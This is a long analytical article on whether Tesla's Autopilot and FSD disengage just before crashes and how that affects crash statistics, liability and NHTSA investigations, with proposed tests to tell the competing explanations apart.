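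Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

The nine crashes make it plausible that Tesla's software can detect too late that its cameras are blinded, and it could then hand back control late without anyone having thought about liability. But they don't yet explain the sixteen crashes, because NHTSA described when the alerts came, not when FSD switched off. If a car gave no alert because it hadn't detected that its cameras were blinded, FSD may well have kept driving until impact instead of switching off just before it.

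The software and sensors also differ. The sixteen crashes involved Autopilot, and they began in 2018, when Tesla still fitted its cars with radar. NHTSA selected the later crashes for poor visibility, whereas video from the earlier ones showed scenes that a driver could have seen in good time. Flashing lights can blur a camera's image of a scene that a person could see clearly, as experts suspected happened in the Montgomery County crash. Sensor failure is therefore plausible in the earlier crashes too, but the FSD investigation can't show that it happened.

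Late warnings can also result from a design choice that isn't meant to deceive. Software that detects blinded cameras needs a threshold. If engineers set it to react to slight haze, the car will warn drivers early and often, mostly for nothing. Setting it to react only when the picture is nearly useless reduces false alarms but makes the real ones late. A company that wants its customers to enjoy the product has a reason to prefer fewer alarms.

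NHTSA appears to be looking at this trade-off. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asks how often the software raised false alarms and how often it missed real problems, where Tesla set the thresholds, and what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

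The letter addresses the abort question much more directly than the one NHTSA sent in August 2022. The agency now asks in which conditions FSD detects poor visibility and disengages, how long passes between the alert and the disengagement, and whether the car brakes or steers while disengaging. For each crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the last 15 seconds, it asks for the time from the last visibility alert to the crash.

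It also asks for emails, meeting notes and test records related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title may mean that someone at Tesla had worried about relying on cameras alone, but a title is weak evidence. The records could show why Tesla chose the sensors it did, but they don't concern the timing of switch-offs.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, as it evidently did with its earlier answers about emergency braking. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or of the agency closing the case.

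The list of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether any missing crashes resemble the nine.

### The aborts that nobody investigated

Investigators don't open a file when Autopilot switches off and the driver takes over without crashing, so every switch-off in the crash files came before a crash. The files leave out the harmless switch-offs that Nordhoff and De Winter heard about and the everyday takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected.

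This affects the timing as well as the number of aborts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system switches off at moments spread evenly between zero and ten seconds before a collision that would otherwise happen, and that drivers avoid the collision if they have at least two seconds' notice. The average notice is five seconds, and four out of five drivers avoid the crash. The crash file contains only the remaining fifth, who had an average of one second's notice. Anyone who studied only the file would conclude that the system hardly ever gives useful notice.

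This supports the handback reading, because successful handbacks don't appear in the crash data. The effect is probably weaker in reality than in the example. Many drivers in NHTSA's frontal crashes had five seconds or more to see the hazard and didn't use that time, so longer notice from Autopilot wouldn't have prevented all of the crashes. A system that never gives more than half a second's notice would also produce short intervals, so crash files alone can't distinguish it from one that usually hands back in good time.

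The crash data also leave out many minor crashes. Tesla mostly receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send it. In a national sample for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla had received no report through its data link.

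A crash may therefore go unrecorded if the driver brakes hard enough to turn a 50 mph impact into a 10 mph bump. If so, the share of drivers who did nothing until the last second is probably lower among all Autopilot crashes than the 82 and 78 percent that NHTSA found. Autopilot may also have switched off earlier in the unrecorded crashes, because earlier braking cancels it sooner.

NHTSA's crash files depend heavily on what carmakers learn and report, and on which crashes journalists choose to cover. Of the 467 crashes the agency kept, 421 appeared in the media or in carmakers' reports under its 30-second rule, while only 12 appeared in owners' complaints to the agency. A crash could come from several sources.

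Outsiders trying to check the agency's work have even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, covered three deadly US crashes revealed by NHTSA filings and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal records. Even complete records of those crashes couldn't show how many similar switch-offs ended with the driver taking over and avoiding a crash.

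## Whether a late switch-off changes crash counts or who is blamed

Tesla says it attributes a crash to FSD if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash. According to its *Article 39* page, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, this captures crashes in which the driver disengages the system late and those in which it "aborts on its own shortly before impact". If Tesla counted only crashes in which its system was still on at impact, an abort half a second earlier would improve its crash figures.

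### Five seconds in Tesla's own statistics

Tesla was already using this rule for Autopilot before NHTSA reported the late aborts in June 2022, so it didn't invent the rule in response to that controversy. In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla wrote that it counted any crash in which Autopilot "was deactivated within 5 seconds before a crash", and InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes almost the same words from a Tesla quarterly report.

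The rule may be even older. Tesla has published crash rates for every quarter since the third quarter of 2018, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023). It isn't clear whether the company counted the earliest crashes by the state of the system at impact, but if it did, late switch-offs could have made the system look safer in its first few reports.

Without the rule, late aborts could make FSD's crash rate look much lower. Based on Tesla's average daily crash counts for January to October 2025, cars driving on FSD had about 142 major collisions in 1.21 billion miles on North American highways. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another one-time restraint. Teslas with active safety features but a human driving had about 2,430 in 11.41 billion miles. Per mile, the FSD rate was about 45 percent lower.

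Suppose that FSD had switched off during the last second in 47 of those 142 crashes, a number invented for illustration. If Tesla classified crashes by whether FSD was on at impact, it would count all 47 as manual, and FSD's rate would look 64 percent lower instead of 45 percent. Under the five-second rule, all 47 still count as FSD crashes.

The figures matter a good deal to Tesla. Goodall describes Tesla's reports as the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports that Tesla also published European crash figures in September to support its application for EU-wide approval of FSD, ahead of a committee vote on 6 October.

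All of this assumes that Tesla applies its rule correctly. The company says that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, worked with it for several months to check the data behind the *Article 39* page, including whether each crash was listed under the right type of control. But Tesla told NHTSA that it hadn't consistently identified crashes with FSD engaged. Any crashes it missed would be left out of the FSD count, whether the window was five seconds or any other length.

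### Thirty seconds in federal reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order uses a longer window. According to Electrek's summary, it covers crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed a tow. The table applies three counting rules to four invented crashes.

| Abort interval | Counted if on at impact | Counted if on within 5 seconds | Counted if on within 30 seconds |
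|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 s | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 s | No | No | Yes |
| 40 s | No | No | No |
| Crashes counted | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under Tesla's rule and NHTSA's, the half-second crash counts just as it would if the system had stayed on until impact. To lower its published crash rate, Tesla would have to make the software quit more than five seconds before the car hit, and to avoid a federal report, more than 30 seconds before. (Logs could show whether real switch-offs bunch up just outside those limits.)

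To keep a crash out of Tesla's five-second window, the software would have to recognise it and switch off more than five seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds and can stop in less than 60 on a dry road. Software that could recognise a crash that early could also brake and avoid it, so it would be strange to design it to switch off instead.

A company also has less to gain from a late switch-off in the federal reports, because NHTSA doesn't collect the miles driven with each system, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Tesla does dislike the raw total, which Electrek puts at nearly 4,000 crashes, or roughly 85 percent of the industry's reports. Tesla says in its FAQ, as quoted in a Cybertruck Owners Club forum thread started by REM, that it reports more crashes because its large fleet is fully connected and other makers' cars are less so.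 That fits what NHTSA found about how those makers learn of crashes. Whatever explains Tesla's share, switching off half a second before a crash wouldn't remove any crashes from its total.

### Whether five seconds is long enough

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal think Tesla's five-second window is too short. In a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June (U.S. Senate, 2026), they contrasted it with the agency's 30 seconds and argued that dangerous behaviour by the software can force a driver to disengage it "moments before a collision". They credited the point about the five seconds to a Reuters investigation published in May.

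Their example doesn't fit the complaint very well, because a driver who takes over moments before a collision usually does so within the five-second window. The engineer Philip Koopman made a better version of the argument in *New Tesla FSD safety data* in November 2025. He wrote that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so Tesla's five-second cutoff leaves out some crashes to which FSD may have contributed.

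Takeover times help show which crashes fall outside Tesla's five-second window. Suppose FSD switches off at 65 mph with a parked truck ahead, and the driver then brakes at 0.8 g. An average driver in an urgent situation starts braking after about 2.25 seconds, so the car has slowed to about 17 mph five seconds after the switch-off. Any crash after that, which Tesla's rule leaves out, is fairly slow. A driver holding a phone takes about 1.33 seconds longer to brake, so the car is still doing about 40 mph at the five-second mark. If it hits the truck a moment later, Tesla counts a serious crash as manual driving, even though the driver braked as soon as could be expected of someone holding a phone.

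NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal crashes. In 19 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it for more than ten seconds before the crash. A driver who can miss a hazard for that long could also miss lane steering switching off.

It's hard to say how many crashes a longer window would add, but NHTSA's review of accidental Autosteer switch-offs allows a rough estimate. In that review, 43 of 55 crashes happened within five seconds of the override, and the other 12 took longer. If FSD's highway crashes divided in the same proportion, Tesla would have to reclassify about 40 manual-driving crashes as FSD crashes, and FSD's advantage would shrink from 45 percent to about 28 percent. This probably overstates the effect, because FSD must have stayed on until impact in some of the 142 crashes, and because the 55 crashes were of one unusual type. Still, the objection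 is serious, and Tesla could answer it by publishing its crash rates for several windows.

A thirty-second window has the opposite problem of counting too many crashes. A car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in that time, far enough for the driver to switch FSD off on purpose, leave the highway and crash at the end of the ramp for reasons unrelated to FSD. NHTSA has described its order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. Overcounting makes sense for an early warning, but it would distort a crash rate.

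None of this concerns an abort in the last second, which even a two-second window would catch.

### Crashes that leave no record

The senators and Koopman also object that some crashes never reach Tesla's database, because a violent enough crash destroys the equipment that would report it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

Losing the worst crashes from the statistics could distort them badly, but the timing of the switch-off doesn't affect whether a crash is lost. These crashes go missing whether FSD was on at impact, had switched off half a second earlier or had been off all day.

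Koopman says the missing crashes bias the comparisons in FSD's favour. He is clearly right about Tesla's comparison with the US average, because that average is based on police-reported crashes and doesn't depend on a working transmitter. He may be wrong about the comparison between FSD and manual driving in Tesla's own cars. Manually driven Teslas lose records in the same way, so the ratio between the two would hardly change unless FSD's crashes were more likely to destroy the equipment.

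Reuters also interviewed people who had worked on the software. According to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026), seven of nine former data labelers said they wouldn't ride in a Tesla running on FSD, and a former self-driving engineer disputed the company's safety statistics. The labelers reviewed video of how the cars drove, so their distrust is evidence about the driving but not about whether Tesla counts crashes properly.

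### Choices that move the figures more

Anyone at Tesla who wanted to make the crash numbers look better had easier ways to do it than changing how the car behaves in the last second before a crash. The simplest was to choose a favorable comparison.

Drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, where crashes are rarer. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses figures from a study of instrumented Teslas in which 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of manually driven miles. In a large study of ordinary drivers, the crash rate per mile was about twice as high off freeways as on them.

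If the freeway crash rate is 1 and the rate elsewhere is 2.01, Autopilot's mix of 93 percent freeway driving gives an average rate of 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01, or about 1.07. The manual mix, with 30 percent freeway driving, gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01, or about 1.71. Autopilot would therefore appear to crash 37 percent less often even if switching it on made no difference. Goodall found that Autopilot's claimed advantage of 43 percent fell to 10 percent once he controlled for freeway driving.

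Tesla now separates highways from other roads, which deals with part of the problem. It acknowledges that it still doesn't control for traffic, weather or time of day across its fleet, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions.

The comparison with the US average has a different weakness, which is that it defines major collisions in two ways. Tesla counts its own collisions as major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. Its national figure comes from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger car needed towing, and many of those didn't set off an airbag. Tesla says this sample comes closest to its own definition. The senators replied that federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used.

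In January 2023 Tesla revised its past quarterly reports, saying it had found crashes without an airbag deployment, crashes counted more than once and faulty mileage records. Goodall compared the old and new figures and found that the revisions lowered Autopilot's reported crash rate by 3.6 percent on average, though changes in individual quarters ranged from an 11 percent fall to a 13 percent rise.

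The other half of the revision mattered far more. Tesla had reported separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and it now merged the two. The table shows the effect on the first quarter of 2021, the most extreme case, in crashes per 100 million miles.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
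| Manual, with active safety features | 48.8 | No longer separate |
| Manual, without active safety features | 102.2 | No longer separate |
| All manual driving | Not given | 101.6 |

Before the revision, readers could compare Autopilot's crash rate with the rate for manual driving with active safety features, which was about twice as high. Afterwards, they could compare it only with a rate nearly five times as high. In its 2019 Impact Report, Tesla had used the safer of the two manual groups as its figure for driving without Autopilot.

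Goodall couldn't explain the merged rate. Emergency braking is on by default in a Tesla, so most manual miles should fall in the group with active safety features, and the merged rate should be close to 48.8. He considered whether Tesla required every feature to be active to count a crash in that group, but some features work only at different speeds and can never be active together. Tesla may have used some other scheme or left data out.

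Combining the two groups more than doubled Autopilot's apparent advantage for that quarter, without any change to the cars' software. This isn't proof of manipulation, and Tesla has gone back to separating the groups on its *Article 39* page.

### What companies say after a crash

The time windows used to count crashes don't apply to what a company tells reporters. The company can truthfully say that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact even if Autopilot was driving when the crash became unavoidable.

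The best early example is Arianna Simpson's crash in California on 26 April 2016, after which Tesla said she had switched Autopilot off by braking. She told Ars Technica that she "slammed on the brakes" when her Model S didn't slow for a car that had stopped suddenly ahead, and that she was probably still doing 40 mph when she hit it. *Another Tesla Model S May Have Crashed While Driving Itself* (Courtney, 2016) reports Tesla's statement that the braking in its logs had deactivated automatic emergency braking as well as cruise control. *Drivers Blame Tesla's Self-Driving Features for Crashes* (In Compliance Magazine) adds Tesla's claim that pressing the pedal "instantly" returned the car to manual mode.

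Both accounts can be true. If Simpson brushed the brake pedal early and then waited for Autopilot to stop the car, she had already switched it off, and Tesla's explanation is a good one. Digital Trends understood the company to be saying roughly this. But if the braking in the log was the emergency stop she described, Autopilot had already failed to react, and her braking explains only why it was off when she hit the other car.

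The press accounts don't give the time of the brake signal, which would settle the question. If the driver was doing 65 mph and braked at 0.8 g, slowing to 40 mph would have taken about 1.4 seconds. Under the rule in Tesla's later reports, that is short enough for the crash to count as an Autopilot crash, provided that an airbag or other restraint deployed. If that is what happened, Tesla publicly cleared Autopilot of a crash that it would have included in its Autopilot crash statistics under that rule.

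The reporting at the time relied on Tesla's own claims. In *Tesla Drivers Claim Autopilot Caused Crashes*, Morris (2016) assumed that the company was "citing accurate data" when he drew his lessons.

But Simpson ended Autopilot's control herself, whereas critics suspect that the software quits by itself in the last second and Tesla then announces that it was off. A well-documented case of that kind is hard to find. Hetzner wrote that Musk often made the claim about crashes in general, but a claim that general can't be checked against a log.

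Tesla has blamed drivers just as readily when its system was on. In the same week as Simpson's complaint, a Utah owner, Jared Overton, said his parked Model S had driven itself into a trailer. Tesla replied that seconds earlier he had started Summon, which moves the car with no one in it, and cited its warning that the car may not detect overhanging objects. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier, according to Cars.com's *Tesla: Autopilot Activated Moments Before Fatal California Crash*.

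Some statements that the driver was in control have held up, as in the Von Ohain and Katy cases, but neither defence depended on the system switching off in the last second before the crash.

Tesla has also told NHTSA that its system was on, marking the fatal crash in Clute, Texas, "Verified Engaged". Basenor's *Fatal Model Y FSD Crash Confirmed by Tesla Data* reports that Tesla's data confirmed FSD was engaged in a crash in Batavia, Illinois, on 25 March 2026, which killed a passenger. Basenor is a vendor's blog that relays Electrek's findings, so it's a weak source for the details. It would be odd for Tesla to put "engaged" on a federal form if it had designed the late abort to let it deny involvement.

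But few people can connect the form with the crash. Tesla asks NHTSA to keep the details confidential, and Electrek had to match the redacted report with a police report to identify the Batavia crash. According to the U.S. Senate letter, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows this. Redaction hides a system's involvement from the public much better than a late abort does, and it works just as well when the system was on at impact.

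### Police reports and courts

Police can't normally tell what the software was doing, and Goodall notes that their crash records don't include whether an automated driving system was running. Unless someone obtains the car's log, the report will be about the person in the driver's seat, however long before the crash the system switched off.

The time between switch-off and crash hardly affects the driver's legal position either. When NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD in 2025, it wrote that the driver of a Level 2 car "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". Tesla takes the same position in *Article 39*, so switching off does not increase the driver's responsibility.

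A claim against Tesla is different, because a defective design can contribute to a crash even when the driver is also at fault. A late abort should be a poor defence against such a claim. A car heading for a parked truck at 65 mph passes the last point where braking could stop it in time about 1.85 seconds before impact. If Autopilot aborts 0.8 seconds before impact, it was still driving when the car passed that point. A victim's lawyer could even use the abort against Tesla, by arguing that the system switched off when its help mattered most.

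A late abort could still help Tesla with people who don't look closely. An insurance adjuster, juror or reporter who reads that Autopilot was off at impact may not ask how long it had been off. If the late switch-off is meant to shield Tesla from liability, this is its most plausible benefit. It's also the hardest to measure, because a claim dropped for this reason never reaches a verdict.

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault, so the driver's responsibility evidently didn't cancel the company's. It is unclear whether the timing of a switch-off played any part in Tesla's defence. Koopman writes that, in one dispute over evidence, Tesla claimed not to have a severe-crash report that the car had sent to it.

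If that is right, the abort interval matters less in court than who has the log. A plaintiff with the complete log can show a jury that Autopilot drove until 0.8 seconds before impact. But Tesla often hands over only a small part of it, as Sanguinetti and Slavik complain, and a plaintiff who receives only the state of the system at impact may never learn that Autopilot was on until just before the crash.

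## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

If Tesla designed Autopilot to be off at impact, some aborts should have no trigger except the approaching crash. If the late abort is a by-product of emergency braking or a startled driver's reaction, nearly every abort should follow one of those events. The table compares what investigators should find under each explanation.

| What to examine | Liability-shield reading | Artifact reading | Handback reading |
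|---|---|---|---|
| Event just before the abort | Often nothing except a predicted crash | AEB, the driver's braking or steering, or a fault | The system loses track of the road or the obstacle, usually with a take-over alert |
| Near misses | Aborts only where the software expected a crash | Aborts wherever the same triggers occur | Aborts wherever the system loses track, many with time to spare |
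| Braking after the abort | No firm prediction | Continues if AEB was the trigger, otherwise depends on the driver | Fades gradually, or continues until the driver takes over |
| Spread of abort intervals | Narrow, or piled up just beyond an attribution window | Wide, following the timing of AEB and of drivers' reactions | Wide, with many long intervals |
| Other makers' cars | Late aborts mainly where the maker gains from them | Similar wherever the same triggers cancel the system | Similar in systems with similar limits |
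| After a reporting rule changes | Intervals move to suit the new rule | No change unless the sensors, brakes or cancellation rules change | No change unless detection improves |

More than one explanation could be right, since the system may abort after emergency braking in one crash and after losing track of the lane in another. No published study appears to have run any of the six tests below on crashes in which driver assistance aborted late, though some research on ordinary takeovers comes close.

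### What changed just before the abort

The most direct test is to align the car's signals on one clock and see what changed just before Autopilot switched off. An investigator would need records of the brake pedal, the force on the steering wheel, any fault codes, and the states of Autopilot and automatic emergency braking (AEB). The investigator could then sort the shutoffs by which signal changed first.

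The recorded order of two events is reliable only if they are further apart than the time between readings, so a log that samples the brake pedal once a second would be too coarse.

NHTSA asked Tesla for most of these signals in its August 2022 letter. It requested the timing of AEB and the driver's inputs, the system's mode, the car's firmware version and the first alert. It also asked about any "defeat device", a gadget that fools the hands-on-wheel check. The letter bases the moment of impact on when the airbag control module wakes up, which would give every crash the same zero point. But NHTSA didn't ask for fault codes, so it might not be able to explain an abort with no AEB and no driver input.

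Wang and Zhou have published the closest study to this test. Their data cover 99 vehicle models from 23 makes, with up to 100 readings a second for ten seconds before and after each switch-off. They separate the driver's first action from the moment the system disengages, as the test requires, and in most takeovers with braking or steering the driver acted first. However, they collected takeovers rather than crashes, and they kept a switch-off only if the system then stayed off for a minimum time. A recording that ended in a crash half a second after an abort might therefore not have qualified.

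The most informative crashes would be ones where the car detected the obstacle but AEB didn't fire, the driver did nothing and no part failed. Autopilot should still be on at impact under the artifact reading, because nothing has cancelled it, but should abort anyway under the liability-shield reading. Culver City is one such crash, and Autopilot stayed on. NHTSA's sixteen crashes could include more, since AEB intervened in only about half of them.

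### How much twelve crashes out of sixteen would prove

Suppose the logs showed that 12 of the 16 aborts followed AEB or a driver input. How strongly that favours the artifact reading depends on how often we would expect such a trigger under each reading. As an invented example, we might expect one in 90 percent of aborts under the artifact reading and in 30 percent under the liability-shield reading.

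Each of the 12 aborts with a trigger is then 0.9/0.3, or 3, times as probable under the artifact reading. Each of the 4 without one is 0.1/0.7, or one-seventh, as probable. Multiplying these together gives

3¹² × (1/7)⁴ = 531,441 / 2,401 ≈ 221.

The result is about 221 times as likely under the artifact reading as under the liability-shield reading. Someone who started out thinking the liability-shield reading ten times as likely as the artifact reading should now think the artifact reading about 22 times as likely.

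This calculation assumes that the crashes are independent under a given reading, so knowing the trigger in one wouldn't help us predict the trigger in another. That isn't quite true, because many of the cars may have run the same software. If one car cancels Autopilot when AEB fires, another with the same version will too, so the second log adds little evidence. If the sixteen crashes contained only as much information as four independent ones, three of them with a trigger, the ratio would be 3³/7, or about 4 to 1.

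The answer is also very sensitive to the inputs. Reclassifying a single crash changes the ratio by a factor of 21. With 11 triggered aborts instead of 12, the ratio falls to about 11 to 1, and with 10 the evidence favours the liability-shield reading by about 2 to 1. The evidence also favours that reading by about 2 to 1 if the count stays at 12 but 60 percent of aborts would follow AEB or a driver input even under the liability-shield reading. Investigators should therefore settle on the percentages, and on how to classify doubtful cases, before they open the logs.

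A worse problem is that more logs can't separate the two readings if Tesla wrote its AEB cancellation rule in order to have Autopilot off at impact. Under this version of the liability-shield reading, 90 percent of aborts would also follow AEB or a driver input. Each crash is then equally probable under both readings, so the ratio stays at exactly 1 no matter how many crashes are logged.

Aligning the logs can therefore refute only the simpler suspicion, that the software detects an imminent crash and switches off in response. Revealing a hidden motive for the rule would require records of why Tesla wrote it.

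### Dangerous moments that ended safely

Crash files can't show what Autopilot does in equally dangerous moments that end without a crash, so researchers would match each crash with near misses that looked just as dangerous a couple of seconds earlier. For example, a car travelling at 65 mph, 60 metres from a parked truck, needs about 0.7 g of braking to stop in time, so they would match its crash with near misses that also needed about 0.7 g. They would then compare how often Autopilot aborted, when, and what happened beforehand.

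Researchers would have to measure the danger before automatic emergency braking (AEB) or the driver acted. Matching cars by how close they came to hitting something would be circular, because braking partly determines that.

A rule meant to switch Autopilot off before a crash would have to rely on predictions, some of which would be wrong. If Tesla had written such a rule, Autopilot should sometimes abort in near misses even though neither AEB nor the driver intervened, for example when a vehicle ahead pulls out of the lane at the last moment. If many of these aborts came at the same predicted time to impact, say 0.7 seconds, they would be hard to explain any other way.

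If the artifact explanation is right, Autopilot should cancel just as reliably when AEB prevents a crash as when it fails to. Many aborts several seconds before a predicted collision would support the handback explanation, especially if drivers usually took over in time.

Wang and Zhou used a similar design to compare episodes in which a driver took over while closing on another vehicle with episodes from the same drives in which the system stayed on. The comparison episodes had similar starting speeds and no other switch-off nearby, and the main analysis included only episodes in which the driver had done nothing before the gap began to close. Someone with crash data could use the same method to compare crashes with near misses. But Wang and Zhou couldn't see which vehicle a factory system was tracking, so their data can't show whether it had lost track of the one ahead.

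Studies of everyday driving can supply near misses but hardly any serious crashes. One of the larger projects, MIT-AVT, followed 122 participants over 511,000 miles, and researchers have used its data to study how drivers switch Autopilot on and off. At the revised Autopilot crash rate Tesla reported for the first quarter of 2021 (21.6 per 100 million miles), that distance would produce about 0.1 crashes. Tesla's own fleet is the obvious place to find enough near misses and serious crashes.

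California has shown how a regulator could collect reports of harmless switch-offs. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test automated vehicles to report when and where the system disengaged and what happened, according to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025). Researchers have sorted these reports by whether the vehicle ended automated driving, the test operator ended it, or the company had deliberately introduced a fault.

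The reports have weaknesses that a similar rule for Level 2 cars should avoid. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that before 2018 some companies didn't clearly say who or what initiated each disengagement. The state also gave no standard list of causes, so research groups wrote their own.

Nobody collects such reports for cars that ordinary customers drive, such as Teslas. In their June 2026 letter, the two U.S. senators asked NHTSA to require reports of some incidents short of a crash, such as sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency vehicles. They didn't ask for reports of aborts, which would be the most useful addition for this question.

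### Aborts just outside a counting window

Economists look for "bunching" when people may be adjusting a number to satisfy a rule. If a tax break ends at an income of $50,000, and far more people report $49,900 than $50,100, some are probably arranging their income to qualify.

A carmaker gaming a five-second attribution window would leave a similar pattern, with too few aborts 4.5 seconds before the crash and too many at 5.5. If it were gaming the federal window, the excess would fall just beyond 30 seconds.

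If 20 aborts happened between four and six seconds before impact and nobody was gaming the window, about half should fall on each side of five seconds. Fifteen or more would happen earlier than five seconds before impact by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Researchers should repeat the comparison at other points where no rule applies, such as seven and nine seconds. If they found a similar imbalance there, the cause would be something other than the rule.

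The published figures are too coarse for a proper test, but they don't suggest bunching. The sixteen abort intervals in NHTSA's average add up to less than sixteen seconds, so at most three can have been longer than five seconds and none longer than 30. Most of the accidental Autosteer switch-offs that NHTSA analyzed in detail also came inside the five-second window. They don't directly test what the software does by itself, but a company trying to keep crashes out of the count would want most of them to fall outside that window.

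Bunching tests can't help with the simpler claim that Autopilot was "off at impact". The cutoff for that claim is the moment of impact, and we would expect many aborts just before it under any of the explanations, because that is when AEB activates and frightened drivers brake.

### Software before and after June 2021

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021. If Tesla changed Autopilot's behaviour in response, the time between Autopilot switching off and the crash should differ between software versions from before and after that date.

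The dates in NHTSA's list show that twelve of the sixteen crashes happened before the order and four after it. Autopilot was still on two seconds before impact in at least nine. Even if those nine include all four later crashes, at least five happened before the order. So the order can't be what first led Autopilot to stay on until the last two seconds.

It is harder to tell whether the intervals changed afterwards. If the four later crashes had the four longest intervals, chance would be a poor explanation, because there are 1,820 ways to pick four crashes out of sixteen. But with so few crashes, a modest change would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

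Tesla was also removing radar from its cars at about the same time. It had also sent out software updates to help Autopilot detect emergency lights in the dark, and NHTSA asked about those updates in October 2021. They could change how early a car detects a parked police vehicle, and therefore when Autopilot aborts, even if the cancellation rule stayed the same.

Tesla's published crash rates don't help much either. Goodall found that Tesla began using different crash categories in the second quarter of 2021, the same quarter NHTSA issued the order. In the revised figures, Autopilot's crash rate was 8 percent lower in the third quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, and 14 percent lower in the fourth. But the rate had fallen more the year before, by 25 and 17 percent in the same quarters, so there is no sign of a sudden improvement when the order began. Tesla was already using its five-second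 rule, so it had no obvious reason to change its abort timing to improve these rates.

A better test would group crashes by firmware version, which NHTSA asked Tesla to identify for each car, and compare Tesla with other makers. NHTSA sent information requests to twelve of them in 2021, and the order applied across the industry. The timing would be suspicious if only Tesla's intervals had shifted, and only in versions it released soon after the order.

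Later changes to the order are of little use as a test. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable because of a tow alone, but it keeps the 30-second window. It even counts a system as "engaged" if the system rejected or aborted an attempt to switch it on within that window. Tesla would create a better test if it lengthened its own five-second window, as critics want. If Tesla moved to ten seconds and its systems then began to abort eleven seconds before a crash, that would be strong evidence of gaming.

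### Replays and soft targets

Engineers can replay a recorded crash by feeding the car's camera images and other signals into the same software on a test bench. If the software aborts at the same point, they can look for the condition that caused the abort. They can then remove the cancellation rule and replay the scene.

A replay works only while the altered software gives the same commands as the original. If the altered software brakes earlier, the recorded images no longer match where the car would be. From that moment the engineers need a simulator that generates new images, and they have to worry about whether it is realistic.

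A track test avoids this problem. The car drives at a soft target, usually a foam copy of a vehicle, which it can hit without serious damage. A machine applies a light, steady force to the wheel, enough to satisfy the hands-on check but not enough to cancel Autosteer. Nobody touches the pedals. The test has four versions.

| | Abort rule active | Abort rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| AEB on | Shows what the car does as sold | Shows whether keeping Autopilot on changes the impact speed |
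| AEB off | Shows whether Autopilot still aborts without emergency braking | Shows what Autopilot would do alone |

Only Tesla can easily remove the rule, but outsiders could run both versions in the left-hand column. Goodall notes that a Tesla owner can turn AEB off from a menu while parked, and that it turns back on at the start of the next drive. If Autopilot still switched off half a second before reaching the target, with AEB off and no movement of the wheel or pedals, neither emergency braking nor the driver could explain it. However, the menu setting might disable automatic braking without stopping the software from declaring an AEB event and cancelling Autopilot, so the testers would also need to read the car's internal messages.

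The tests would also need a fair number of runs, because even if Autopilot aborted in all ten of ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74 percent. Running the same test on other makers' cars would show whether they also turn off lane steering when automatic emergency braking activates.

Track tests mainly measure how the abort affects safety. Investigators found that cruise control in an older Model S could brake at up to 0.5 g. If cruise control is braking that hard and AEB doesn't fire, aborting 0.8 seconds before impact could add almost 9 mph to the speed of the crash. If AEB is already braking harder, the abort may make no difference to the speed.

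The results would be only indirect evidence of why the rule exists. The rule would be easy to defend as engineering if it made crashes no worse and stopped two controllers from giving the brakes different commands. Adding 9 mph to an impact would require a very good reason, and if Tesla had seen such results, it would need to explain why it kept the rule.

### Tesla's stated reasons

To find out why Tesla wrote the rule, someone has to read the requirements, the records of each change and the testimony of the people involved.

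NHTSA asked for much of this in 2022. It told Tesla to list every change since the start of production that related, or might relate, to driver attention or to detecting and responding to objects, with the date and reason for each, and any such changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked for the full depositions of Tesla's employees and company representatives, and experts' reports, from lawsuits over Autopilot crashes.

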